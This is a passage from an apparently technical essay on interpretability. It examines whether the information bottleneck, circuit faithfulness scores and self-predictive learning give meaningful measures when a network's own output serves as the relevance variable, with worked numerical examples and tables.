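| β | Information about the image | Information about the digit | Hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 11.5 bits | 3.3 bits | Ten spread-out clusters |
| Above 0, up to about 0.45 | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits | Ten compact clusters |
| Above about 0.45 | 0 bits | 0 bits | One cluster |

The middle row corresponds to the corner. The theory predicts the collapse to a single cluster at β = 1, but it appeared at 0.45. Kolchinsky and colleagues attribute the difference to practical details of their optimisation, and they acknowledge that the method may miss the best solution, estimates mutual information imperfectly and can express only some representations. The theorem establishes where the true optimum lies, so the early collapse is a result of this training method.

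The squared objective did find intermediate points, giving ten clusters at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2. In one solution with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently. The ten digits are about equally common, so all 45 ways to single out two of them score nearly the same.

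The experiment could not have produced copy-or-forget solutions, because a network that adds noise of a fixed size to a function of the image cannot erase an image at random. The experiment illustrates that the groupings are arbitrary, while the argument for random forgetting depends on the proof.

Real labels are rarely a perfect function of the input, so Kolchinsky and colleagues also bound how far off their results can be when the labels only nearly follow one. Suppose there are ten classes and the labels depart from the function in 0.5% of cases. By their formulas, some copy-or-forget representation comes within 0.37 bits of the best possible prediction at every budget. The layers of a classifier that predicts by the function can differ by at most 0.10 bits in how much information they hold about the label.

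### From the true label to the network's own answer

All of this concerns the true label, which Kolchinsky and colleagues keep separate from the network's prediction. They assume very little about the prediction. Applying their theorems to a relevance variable that the network computes is therefore an inference from their work, but a small one, because the theorems require a discrete target that is a function of the input and place no condition on where that function comes from.

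This requirement can fail for human labels, because annotators disagree about some images and engineers sometimes smooth the labels during training. It holds by construction for the top answer of a deterministic network, provided the network breaks ties in a fixed way. The bottleneck curve for that answer is then exactly min(b, H(R)), with the same corner and the same copy-or-forget solutions.

The network's own answer is in one respect a worse target than the label. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the function f completely can write down an optimal representation for every point on the curve without any optimisation. Nobody has a complete formula for which images show a border collie, which is why people train classifiers. But when R is the network's answer, f is the network, which a researcher can run. The researcher can therefore get the whole curve, and a solution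 for each point on it, before examining any hidden layer.

Choosing a richer variable doesn't help. If R is a language model's final hidden state, H(R) = H(X), so the corner moves to the far end of the curve, and the copy-or-forget solution at each point copies or forgets the entire prompt.

### Sampled tokens

A token drawn at random from the output distribution is not a function of the input, so the deterministic proof no longer applies. Take the earlier example of a network that answers "yes" with probability 0.9 for half its inputs and 0.1 for the rest. If T reports which half the input belongs to, but the report is erased half the time, T uses 0.5 bits and carries 0.27 bits about the answer. If T instead always reports a half, but names the wrong one 11% of the time, it still uses 0.5 bits but carries 0.30 bits about the answer. Random forgetting is therefore no longer optimal, although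 the margin is small.

The curve can have straight parts even when every token has some chance of appearing. Kolchinsky and colleagues state in a footnote, citing earlier work, that the curve is strictly concave in this case, meaning that it bends everywhere. But *The Cardinality Bound on the Information Bottleneck Representations is Tight* (Benger, Asoodeh and Chen, 2023) gives a family of counterexamples. In one of them, a network has three possible answers, each of which is the most likely one for a third of inputs. The network gives the most likely answer with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Every answer is always possible, but the curve still begins with a straight segment. Along that segment, the optimal representations discard the input with some probability and otherwise keep a noisy version of the most likely answer.

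A real language model's sampled output, with its many thousands of possible tokens, has neither of these forms, so the shape of its curve is an open question. But full layers still tie when the output is sampled.

### Is the corner point worth having?

Kolchinsky and colleagues answer their own first result by noting that the corner, the point of greatest compression without any loss of prediction, may be exactly what a researcher wants. If so, it's an advantage that almost any β leads there. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) adopts this kind of point as its goal and calls it Minimum Necessary Information. At that point, the representation holds all the information the task needs and no more.

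This is a good reply when the target is the true label, because a network's output can then be away from the corner, as it is for the network that reports spades instead of colours. When the target is the network's own answer, the output is always at the corner, because it carries H(R) bits about the input and H(R) bits about itself. This is true before training, after training and after any damage to the weights.

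A defender can still reply that the solution at the corner is informative even if its score is not. Keeping exactly what matters for the output requires grouping the inputs by the output they produce, and this grouping depends on the weights. The original three-bit network groups its inputs by whether A and B differ, while the rewired one groups them by A. So the weight-independence test shows that the score is uninformative, but not that the circularity leaves nothing to learn.

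Those who think the measure is empty can answer that this sorting only lists which inputs produce which outputs. For the three-bit network, one can write the whole list from eight runs without looking at layer 1 or layer 2. This answer is persuasive for full layers, where the measure adds nothing to the list, but weaker for single components such as A, whose scores depend on the weights.

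## The view that the network's own output is the right reference

Defenders of internal relevance variables reply to the charge of emptiness that the network is the thing they want to explain. An explanation of a network should therefore agree with what the network does, whether or not the network is right, just as a summary of a novel should agree with the novel even where the novel gets its history wrong.

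### Explaining a network's mistakes

Outside labels can be used to check whether a network is correct, but an explanation also has to cover its mistakes. In *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with 87% accuracy on test reviews. The network misclassified a negative review of a gangster film as positive. The reviewer disliked the film's soft treatment of gangsters but used words such as "enjoyable" and "exciting". Using a method that looks for the words that best predict the network's answer, Bang and colleagues traced the mistake to these words.

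If the relevance variable were the true label, the method would search for words that reveal the reviewer's disapproval. Those words explain why the review is negative, but not why the network answered "positive".

The same issue comes up in research on circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) noticed that researchers used "faithfulness" for two goals. Some wanted to find the components that help a network do a task well, while others wanted every component that affects its behaviour, for better or worse. *MIB* therefore uses a performance ratio for the first goal and a model distance for the second.

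Suppose a network scores the right answer 4 points above a wrong one, and the gap is 0 when every component is switched off. A circuit that leaves out a harmful component might have a gap of 5, or 1.25 times the network's. The extra 0.25 raises the circuit's performance ratio, but the model distance treats it as an error. Both scores combine results from circuits of many sizes. Mueller and colleagues recommend the model distance for explaining the full algorithm, including undesirable behaviour. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the ideal model distance, 0, as no difference between the circuit and the full model in predicting the correct answer.

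Even the model distance uses an outside label, because someone has to say which answer is correct before measuring the gap. But the label only determines what to measure, and the value that the circuit should reach still comes from the network.

### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a philosophical basis for this view. They argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour. The steps by which it computes an output from the features it has learned are this explanation, which they call the ur-explanation. A researcher's explanation has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the network's own over some set of inputs. Behavioural faithfulness is weaker and requires only that the explanation and the network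 produce the same outputs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that meet four conditions:

- Model-level: the explanation is about the network itself, not the software around it, such as the procedure that samples tokens.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- Causal-mechanistic: it follows a continuous chain of causes from the input to the output.
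- Falsifiable: it makes testable predictions, as their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), puts it.

The model-level condition favours the output distribution over a sampled token as the relevance variable, because the random draw takes place outside the network.

This account answers part of the charge of circularity. The network's computation exists before anyone tries to explain it. The researcher's explanation is separate and may not match it, so comparing the two can surprise the researcher. The falsifiability condition also rules out the empty claims that saturation produces, because they make no predictions that could turn out false.

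The account supports using the network as the right reference, but it doesn't justify using only the network's output. Explanatory faithfulness requires a match at every layer, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi state that matching outputs are not enough if the algorithms differ.

The account also doesn't determine which activations matter. A record of every activation for a given input would match the network perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a record the "straightforward explanation". It is always available and amounts to a formal proof that the network gives a particular output for that input, but it is too long to be illuminating. A useful explanation has to leave things out, and deciding what to leave out requires a standard of relevance, which the relevance variable was supposed to provide. Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer that the right level of detail depends on the purpose, so part of the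 standard comes from the person asking rather than from the network. For example, someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly.

### Selecting parts of the input

Researchers were building the network's output into their methods well before this philosophical defence. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a second network, the explainer, to choose a fixed number of features from each input, such as ten words from a review. The explainer maximises

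I(X_S;R)

where X_S is the selected part of the input and R is an answer drawn from the original network's output distribution. Training requires no correct labels, only inputs and the network's responses to them.

Chen and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a problem about message length. For each input x, the best selection S minimises the average of

log₂ 1/P(R|x_S)

over the answers the network might give to x. This is the average number of bits needed to communicate the network's answer to someone who has seen only the selected features. Suppose the network gives "positive" a probability of 0.9. If the selected words alone also imply a probability of 0.9, the message takes 0.47 bits on average. If they leave the two answers equally likely, it takes 1 bit.

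Nobody knows P(R|x_S) exactly for a large network, so Chen and colleagues train another network to predict R from the selected features. The average log-probability it assigns to R can't exceed the average under the true distribution, so it gives a lower bound on the mutual information between R and the selected features, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the selection. Improving the prediction raises this bound.

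Bang and colleagues' method, VIBI, adds a penalty from the information bottleneck. It maximises

I(T;R) − β I(X;T)

where T is the review with all but a few words blanked out.

Kolchinsky and colleagues' result implies that an unrestricted bottleneck on a deterministic answer can be solved by copying the answer. VIBI rules out this solution by requiring T to consist of words from the review, and this restriction matters more here than the compression. The restriction can still fail if the choice of words alone gives away the answer, in which case the result is an encoding explanation.

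Neither method uses information about the network's internals, so two networks that always give the same outputs are equivalent for both methods, even if they compute those outputs differently.

### Finding circuits

Current work on circuits searches among the network's internal connections instead. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, studies GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers (which process each token position separately). A graph with these as its nodes has about 32,000 connections, and the goal is to find a small set that can produce a given behaviour.

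One such behaviour is completing "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" with "John". The researcher also prepares a corrupted sentence, in which a different name changes the answer. To test a circuit, the researcher runs the network on the original sentence but replaces the signal on every connection outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted sentence.

If p is the intact network's output distribution and q is the distribution after this replacement, the KL divergence is

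KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y)/q(y))

It is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Khadka turns it into a faithfulness score:

f = 1 − KL/KL_cut

Here KL_cut is the divergence when the circuit contains no connections. The full network therefore scores 1 and the empty circuit scores 0.

Keeping most of the network easily gives a low KL divergence, so the search also has to favour small circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, describe the usual objective as choosing, among circuits of a fixed size, the one with the lowest average KL divergence. Khadka trains a program to remove connections, with a reward for each removal and a large penalty if f falls below a target. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies newer models, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2, and selects the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness, rather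 than relying on task accuracy alone.

Some faithfulness scores use KL divergence, while others compare only the network's scores for a right and a wrong answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that KL divergence covers the whole output distribution, so it captures changes that comparing a single pair of tokens would miss.

Geng and colleagues also measure how often a circuit's top answer matches the intact network's answer, including when the network is wrong. The exception is a task about comparing years, such as completing "The war lasted from 1812 to 18", where they count any later year as correct. They therefore use an external standard for that task and the network's own output for the rest.

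### Why a restricted candidate can fail

These methods suggest a precise version of the defence. Using the network's output as the relevance variable is harmless if:

1. The researcher fixes the target before searching for an explanation.
2. The candidate explanation is a restricted object, such as ten words or 200 connections.
3. The candidate can fail to reproduce the target.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) meet the first condition in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* by freezing the network's weights while they train an explanation of it. If the weights could also change, training might make the network easier to explain instead of producing an explanation of the original network.

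The second condition avoids saturation. The proof of saturation relied on a full layer determining the output. Part of a layer may leave some uncertainty about the output, and how much depends on the weights.

The three-bit network shows the difference. In the original version, the output is 1 if A and B differ. In the rewired version, the output copies A. Suppose an explanation may keep only some of the input bits, the same ones for every input. The table shows how much information the kept bits carry about the output.

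| Input bits kept | Original network | Rewired network |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the full layer, which saturates in both networks. The other rows are restricted candidates, and most of them fail. No single bit explains the original network's output, and only one pair does. In the rewired network, A alone explains the output. The measure therefore passes the weight-independence test even though the relevance variable is the network's own output.

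The same is true of circuits. When Qasim and colleagues copied the entire residual stream between runs, the KL divergence was zero at every layer because the architecture guaranteed it. Nothing guarantees this for a small set of connections. Khadka compared the circuit that the trained program found for each of seven behaviours with a random circuit of the same size, and all seven random circuits scored 0.00.

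A careful search can fail too. An older method called ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, needed only 67 connections to score 0.94 on predicting a gendered pronoun, but its best score on naming a country's capital was 0.72 across the settings Khadka tried. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a circuit that was found on sentences mentioning two people but scored only 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences mentioning three.

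Replacing signals also distinguishes some components that mutual information can't, such as S in the original three-bit network and its unused duplicate, D. Suppose the output gives a probability of 0.9 to the value of S, and that S has the opposite value on the corrupted input. A circuit that keeps the connections from A and B to S, and from S to the output, has a KL divergence of 0 and a faithfulness score of 1. A circuit that keeps only the connections to D has a divergence of 2.54 bits and a score of 0, the same as an empty circuit, because the output still depends on the corrupted value of S.

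### Can a search game the score?

A search for the highest score may find explanations that score well for the wrong reasons. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

Braun and colleagues raise this objection to their own method. Standard sparse autoencoders learn only to reproduce a layer's activations, so they may spend much of their limited capacity on features that hardly affect the output. Braun and colleagues instead put the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the network, run the remaining layers, and minimise

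KL divergence from the original output + a penalty on feature activity

One reply to the Goodhart objection is that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it is right to optimise for this directly.

This is a good reply if the purpose is to find a small set of features from which the rest of the network can produce its usual output. A high score is then the goal, so the score can't be gamed. But if the purpose is to learn how the network normally produces that output, the score is only a proxy, and the objection still applies.

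Braun and colleagues seem to accept this. They warn that the reconstructed activations could produce the original output through a different pathway in the later layers, and their measurements suggest this can happen. In a second version of the method, they add a penalty for changing the activations of those layers, which moves the target from behavioural faithfulness towards explanatory faithfulness.

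Khadka uses three checks to see whether a circuit is an artefact of the reward. The behaviour should collapse when the circuit is removed, random circuits of the same size should fail, and the circuit should contain components that researchers had already identified by hand. The first two checks use the same output-based score as the search. The third is more independent, because researchers found those components without Khadka's reward. But Khadka notes that the earlier studies also worked by removing components and checking that the behaviour survived. Agreement with them is evidence that the result doesn't depend on one search method, but the reference is still the network's behaviour.

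### Matching outputs and matching computations

The defence shows that the network's output is a legitimate target and that matching it can be an achievement, but an explanation that matches the output could still describe the wrong computation.

A network can compute whether A and B differ in several ways, for example. One network might check whether at least one of them is 1, check whether both are, and output yes if only the first check succeeds. Another might check for A without B, check for B without A, and output yes if either check succeeds. The two networks agree on every input, so the KL divergence between their outputs is zero. But when A and B are both 1, both checks succeed in the first network and both fail in the second. A description of the second network, used to explain the first, would predict every output correctly but get the intermediate steps wrong.

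Circuits can have this problem too, even though they consist of the network's own parts. Replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so those parts may not compute what they normally do. Geng and colleagues found that the worse of two circuits sometimes gets the better faithfulness score, and that these altered inputs contribute to the error.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science to try to connect successful prediction to the right computation. The argument is that the success of scientific theories at predicting new observations would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least approximately true. Likewise, it would be a remarkable coincidence if an explanation that predicts a network's activations at every layer, and holds up when researchers intervene on them, did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

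This argument requires evidence from every layer, so it doesn't apply to an explanation that matches only the output. It is also weaker when the explanation comes from a search, because a program that tries thousands of candidates and keeps the one with the best output score can find a good match without an unlikely coincidence. Testing that candidate on new inputs would show whether the match generalises, but two different computations can agree on new inputs as well.

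Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper describes a real disagreement of this kind. Two research teams analysed the same algorithmic task and produced seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but their proposed mechanisms contradicted each other, so at most one can be correct.

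## The view that a self-referring definition is sound when it has a non-trivial fixed point

Some circular definitions work. The equation x = 1 + x/2 defines x in terms of itself, but only x = 2 satisfies it. Starting from any other number and repeatedly applying the right-hand side gives values that approach 2 (0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on). The equation x = x is also circular, but it is useless as a definition because every number satisfies it.

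The same distinction might justify using a network's own variables to judge what matters inside it. Suppose a procedure takes a candidate relevance variable and returns the part of the input that matters for it. A fixed point is a variable that the procedure returns unchanged. According to this view, the self-reference is sound if the procedure has a non-trivial fixed point, meaning one that is neither a constant nor a full copy of the input.

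### Mutual definition in the information bottleneck

The information bottleneck already contains a circle of this kind. A solution has three parts: an encoder p(t|x), which gives the probability of assigning codeword t to input x; the weights p(t), which say how common each codeword is; and a decoder p(r|t), which says what each codeword implies about R. Tishby and colleagues prove that the best solution satisfies three equations:

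p(t|x) = p(t) × 2^(−β KL(p(r|x)‖p(r|t))) / Z(x)

p(t) = Σₓ p(x) p(t|x)

p(r|t) = Σₓ p(r|x) p(t|x) p(x) / p(t)

Z(x) makes the probabilities for each input add up to 1. The first equation assigns an input to codewords that imply nearly the same thing about R as the input does. It depends on the weights and the decoder, which both depend on the encoder.

To solve the equations, a researcher guesses an encoder, computes the weights and decoder from it, computes a new encoder from those, and repeats. Tishby and colleagues prove that this procedure converges, because no step increases a quantity that is never negative.

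The result is not arbitrary, because p(x) and p(r|x) constrain it and stay the same throughout the loop. When R is a network's own answer, p(r|x) stays fixed as long as the weights do.

The earlier network that answers "yes" with probability 0.9 for half of its inputs and 0.1 for the rest makes a convenient example. Suppose there are two codewords, and the first one receives a fraction a of the inputs in the "yes" half and 1 − a of the others. The first codeword then implies "yes" with probability q = 0.1 + 0.8a, and the next value of a satisfies

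a/(1 − a) = (q/(1 − q))^(0.8β)

With β = 3 and a starting value of 0.6, the sequence runs 0.68, 0.81, 0.93, 0.98 and settles at 0.994, where the codewords separate the two halves almost perfectly. Starting from 0.4, it settles at 0.006, which is the same code with the codewords swapped.

An encoder with a = 0.5 ignores its input and is a fixed point for every β. Each round multiplies a small departure from 0.5 by 0.64β, so the departure grows only if β is above about 1.56. With β = 1, even a good code that starts at a = 0.9 decays to 0.77, then 0.68, and eventually to 0.5. Tishby and colleagues describe critical values of β, like 1.56 here, at which new solutions branch off.

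They also warn that their convergence proof doesn't show that the solution is unique. In the example, the two informative solutions differ only in the names of the codewords, but in larger problems the solutions may differ in substance.

### Every internal variable is a fixed point

Solving the three equations gives a good summary for a given R, but it doesn't determine which R to use. Could a researcher settle the choice of R by requiring it to be a fixed point?

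Consider the procedure "keep the coarsest summary of the input that loses nothing about R", which returns the minimal sufficient statistic. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, show that this summary puts two inputs x and x′ in the same group exactly when

P(R = r | x) = P(R = r | x′) for every r

They conclude that the bottleneck should return the same groups as β goes to infinity.

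Now suppose R is computed from the input, so R = g(X). The probability P(R = r | x) is 1 if g(x) = r and 0 otherwise. Two inputs therefore belong to the same group exactly when g(x) = g(x′). Each group corresponds to one value of R, so the procedure returns R, up to relabeling.

This follows directly from Shalizi and Crutchfield's rule and holds for any function g. The output class, the on-or-off state of any neuron, a hidden state with finitely many values, and an external label that the input determines are all fixed points. The three-bit network has eight possible inputs, which can be grouped in 4,140 ways. All 4,140 groupings are fixed points, just as every value of x satisfies x = x. They include the single group that keeps no information about the input and the eight separate groups that keep all of it.

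A sampled token is a slightly different case because it is not a function of the input. The procedure groups inputs with the same output probabilities, so it replaces the token with the output distribution. Applying the procedure again leaves that distribution unchanged.

Being a fixed point of this procedure is therefore no reason to choose one internal variable over another. A procedure adds content only if it rejects most candidates.

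### Causal states

One way to do this is to require the variable to predict how a process will continue. Shalizi and Crutchfield call two histories of a process equivalent if both give the same probabilities for every possible future. They call each group of equivalent histories a causal state.

Suppose a process produces a string of bits in which the bit after a 1 is always 0, and a fair coin decides the bit after a 0. There are infinitely many possible histories but only two causal states, because the future depends only on the last bit. Two thirds of the bits are 0 in the long run, so storing the causal state takes 0.92 bits. The causal state provides 0.25 bits of information about the future.

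Shalizi and Moore explain in *What Is a Macrostate?* that no summary of the past predicts the observations better than the causal states do. Any other summary that predicts equally well makes all the distinctions that the causal states make, and perhaps more. The causal states are therefore the minimal sufficient statistic of the past for the future, and they are unique except for histories with zero probability. The current causal state also contains everything in the past that helps to predict later causal states.

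This last property is self-referential, and it would be easy to satisfy on its own. Shalizi and Moore point out that someone could put every condition of a system into a single state and always correctly predict that the system will stay in it. Causal states avoid this because they must first predict the observations as well as possible, and then be as simple as possible. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that reversing the order gives a single state, which treats the process as a series of independent coin tosses.

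### Refining a partition until it predicts itself

For a deterministic system with finitely many states, a simple algorithm called partition refinement finds variables that predict their own next values. A partition divides the states into blocks. Groote, Martens and de Vink (2022), in *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement*, call a partition stable if states in the same block always move to the same block. The current block then determines the next one.

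The states of a system that cycles through 0, 1, 2, 3, and back to 0 can be partitioned in 15 ways, and each partition is a fixed point of "keep what matters for R". Requiring stability leaves only three: a single block, which is a constant; four separate states, which are a full copy; and the division into even and odd states, which is neither.

Partition refinement starts from an initial partition, or seed, and splits a block only when its states move to different blocks.

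| Seed | Initial blocks | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the state even? | {0, 2} {1, 3} | {0, 2} {1, 3} | {0, 2} {1, 3} |
| Is the state zero? | {0} {1, 2, 3} | {0} {3} {1, 2} | {0} {1} {2} {3} |
| No question | {0, 1, 2, 3} | {0, 1, 2, 3} | {0, 1, 2, 3} |

The even-or-odd partition is stable, because even states always move to odd ones and odd states to even ones. If the seed instead separates state 0 from the rest, state 3 must be split from states 1 and 2, because only state 3 moves to 0. State 2 must then be split from state 1, because only state 2 moves to 3, and each of the four states ends up in its own block.

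Groote and colleagues describe a shortcut for cycles. The final number of blocks is the length of the shortest repeating pattern in the answers to the seed question, listed in order around the cycle. "Is the state even?" gives 1010, which repeats 10, so there are two blocks. "Is the state zero?" gives 1000, which has no shorter repeating pattern, so there are four.

Each seed has a unique result. *Tight Lower and Upper Bounds for the Complexity of Canonical Colour Refinement* (2015) proves that every initial partition has exactly one coarsest stable refinement for graphs, and Groote and colleagues give the corresponding result for systems that move between states.

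But the result the algorithm finds depends on the seed. A yes-or-no question whose answer isn't the same for every state can split the four states in seven ways. Starting from the even-or-odd split, the algorithm stops at two blocks. The other six splits all end in a full copy, although the system's dynamics are the same in all seven cases.

The usual starting point is the system's visible output. *Efficient and Modular Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* (2018) gives the example of automata, simple machines that accept or reject strings, where the initial partition separates accepting states from the others. Shalizi and Moore describe a similar distinction in physics. The observer's choice of what to measure is subjective, but how far those measurements must be refined to predict their own future is objective, because the system's dynamics determine it. For example, the pressure, volume and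 temperature of an ideal gas near equilibrium need no refinement.

A language model that always picks its most likely next token is also a deterministic system. Its state is the text so far, and each step adds a token. If the seed is the next token, refinement separates two texts whenever their continuations would eventually differ. The resulting variable includes details that affect only the tenth token from now, which a standard based on the next token alone would exclude. Unlike the final hidden state, it may omit a comma that never affects a later token.

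This standard would be broader than next-token prediction, though still based on tokens. It follows from the definition of partition refinement, but nobody could compute it exactly for a large model, because that would require comparing the continuations of every possible text.

### Networks that learn to predict themselves

Partition refinement works with a fixed system and a fixed seed. In self-predictive learning, a network trains to predict its own representations, so training changes both the prediction and its target. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) are a well-known family of such networks. A JEPA might, for example, use the visible part of an image to predict its representation of a hidden part.

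Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, study a network that represents each state of an environment, x, by a vector Φ(x). A predictor P tries to predict the next representation from the current one, and training minimises the average of

‖P(Φ(xₜ)) − Φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

If Φ gives every state the same vector and P always outputs that vector, the loss is zero, but the representation contains no information. Researchers call this collapse. Tang and colleagues contrast this with learning to predict future reward, where each target comes partly from the network but partly from the actual reward in the environment. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *Bridging State and History Representations* that a constant satisfies the self-prediction condition, so researchers must add another condition, such as predicting rewards.

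Yet self-predictive networks often learn useful representations. Tang and colleagues prove that the representation can't collapse in a simplified linear model under two conditions:

- The predictor is always optimal for the current representation.
- The gradient does not flow through the target. Each update treats Φ(xₜ₊₁) as a fixed number, even though the network computed it.

Their proof is short. Write the representation as a matrix Φ with one row per state and one column per coordinate, and let e be the prediction error. If the predictor is optimal, its error is uncorrelated with the representation, because otherwise a better predictor would exist:

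E[Φᵀx eᵀ] = 0

Here x is a vector that selects the row for the current state. When the gradient doesn't flow through the target, Φ changes in proportion to −E[x eᵀ]Pᵀ. Multiplying this by Φᵀ gives zero, and so

d(ΦᵀΦ)/dt = 0

The columns of Φ therefore keep their lengths and the angles between them throughout training, so two coordinates that start out different can't become the same.

Tang and colleagues also tested removing each condition. They trained two-coordinate representations in 100 runs on randomly generated environments, starting with the two columns at right angles. With both conditions, the columns stayed nearly at right angles. When they let the gradient flow through the target, or added noise to the optimal predictor, the columns began to line up. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps, and in other experiments with finite steps, representations partly collapsed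 even when both conditions held.

### What the proof leaves open

Under the theorem, coordinates stay different from each other, which is not quite the same as states staying distinct. Tang and colleagues give a two-state example in which the system switches state with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is. Suppose the representation has only one coordinate, so it gives each state a single number.

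Solving their equations for this case shows that training ends in one of two ways. Either both states get the same number, which is a constant, or they get opposite numbers, which distinguishes them perfectly. The starting point decides which, and about 54% of random starts end with the constant. (Tang and colleagues place the second end point elsewhere, but they also prove that training never lowers a certain score, and that score is zero at the point they name.)

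If two or more coordinates start out independent, at most one can become constant across states, so some information has to survive. But the example shows that even a loop that meets both conditions may have several end points, one of which may be worthless.

The analysis also assumes that the agent follows a fixed policy. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this conflicts with practical systems, which use future actions in their predictions. They extend the analysis to that case and find that the two kinds of training lead to different representations.

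### Is the collapsed solution still there?

Tang and colleagues' proof concerns the path that training takes, and the collapsed solution still minimizes the loss. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) proves this for image networks trained on two tasks: giving similar representations to two altered views of an image, and predicting the representations of hidden regions. If the first task only rewards similarity, a constant representation achieves a loss of zero, the lowest possible, even when the gradient doesn't flow through the prediction target.

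Many systems compute their targets with a momentum encoder, a copy of the network that follows it slowly. Giakoumoglou and colleagues prove that if the network converges to a collapsed solution, the copy does too, so using the copy gives no protection against collapse at convergence. They add a regularizer, a term in the loss that penalizes collapsed representations directly.

Their experiments show that training doesn't necessarily reach a collapsed minimum, even when one exists. They measured effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions a representation uses, here out of 256. They describe the network trained on both tasks without a regularizer as collapsed, but they report its effective rank as 164.5, higher than the 87.5 for their full method. Its features were less useful, however. A simple classifier using its representation reached 38.7% accuracy, and adding the regularizer raised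 this to 49.2%.

De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, ask when a network that starts near collapse will escape. In a linear model, they compare two effects on each direction of the representation: a drive that makes it grow and a decay of strength σ that makes it shrink. The ratio of drive to decay is μ. A small departure from collapse changes at a rate λ that satisfies

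λ² + (b + σ)λ + bσ(1 − μ) = 0

where b is the speed at which the target copy follows the network. With b = σ = 1, a ratio of μ = 2 gives a largest rate of 0.41, so the departure grows. A ratio of 0.5 gives −0.29, and the network falls back into collapse. The boundary is μ = 1, much like the boundary at 0.64β = 1 in the bottleneck example. In both cases the trivial fixed point always exists, and what matters is whether it is stable.

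The theory also suggests a practical remedy, which is to shrink the predictor's weights at the start of training. Halving them doubles μ, because the drive is proportional to their size and the decay to the square of their size. De Melo Costa and colleagues found the predicted boundary in experiments with more than 800 configurations of networks trained on tabular data.

*VJEPA* (2026) gives a more optimistic theorem about a probabilistic version of the architecture. No globally optimal solution is collapsed, provided the targets are diverse. But if the network also computes the targets, collapse could make them all the same, and the theorem would no longer apply.

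### A seed for a learned representation

Another solution, suggested by partition refinement, is to supply a seed. In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict both its next representation and an auxiliary quantity such as the reward. They prove that when both losses reach zero in a deterministic environment, two observations can share a representation only if their auxiliary values are the same now and after every possible sequence of actions.

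The argument is the same as for partition refinement. Two observations with the same representation must have the same predicted auxiliary value, and any given action must lead both to the same next representation. That representation also has a single predicted auxiliary value, and so on. If all the predictions are perfect, the true values can never differ. Yu and colleagues let the gradient flow through the target, so their method lacks one of Tang and colleagues' two conditions. The auxiliary quantity prevents the collapse instead.

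They tested this with pictures containing zero to eight objects. An action added or removed one object, and the reward was 1 for one particular number of objects and 0 for all others. Although the reward has only two values, all nine counts must have different representations. If the rewarded number is four, for example, adding an object to a picture of three earns the reward, while adding one to a picture of five doesn't, so three and five must be represented differently. The same reasoning applies to the other counts.

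| What the encoder learned from | Result |
|---|---|
| Reward and self-prediction | Nine clusters, one for each count |
| Reward only | Three rough groups: 0–2, 3–5 and 6–8 |
| Self-prediction only | One cluster |
| Self-prediction and a random function of the picture | Pictures kept apart, but not organised by count |

In the first case, a separate decoder could not recover the objects' shapes, colours or positions, so the network had discarded details that never affect the reward. In the last case, the decoder recovered the positions and some of the shapes and colours, because the random function gave almost every picture a different value and so pushed the network towards keeping a full copy of each picture. As with the four-state cycle, the environment was the same and the seed determined what the network kept.

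The theorem guarantees only that the network preserves necessary distinctions, not that it merges equivalent observations. The clusters sometimes spread into large blobs during training, and Yu and colleagues plotted them when they were most compact.

### Avoiding collapse is not enough

Hlynsson, Schüler and colleagues (2020), in *Latent representation prediction networks*, compare three ways to prevent a constant representation. The first forces the coordinates to vary and be uncorrelated. The second pushes the representations of unrelated observations apart. The third requires a decoder to reconstruct the observation. All three exclude the constant, but only reconstruction gives the network a target it did not compute itself. Reconstruction also pushes the representation towards a full copy of the observation.

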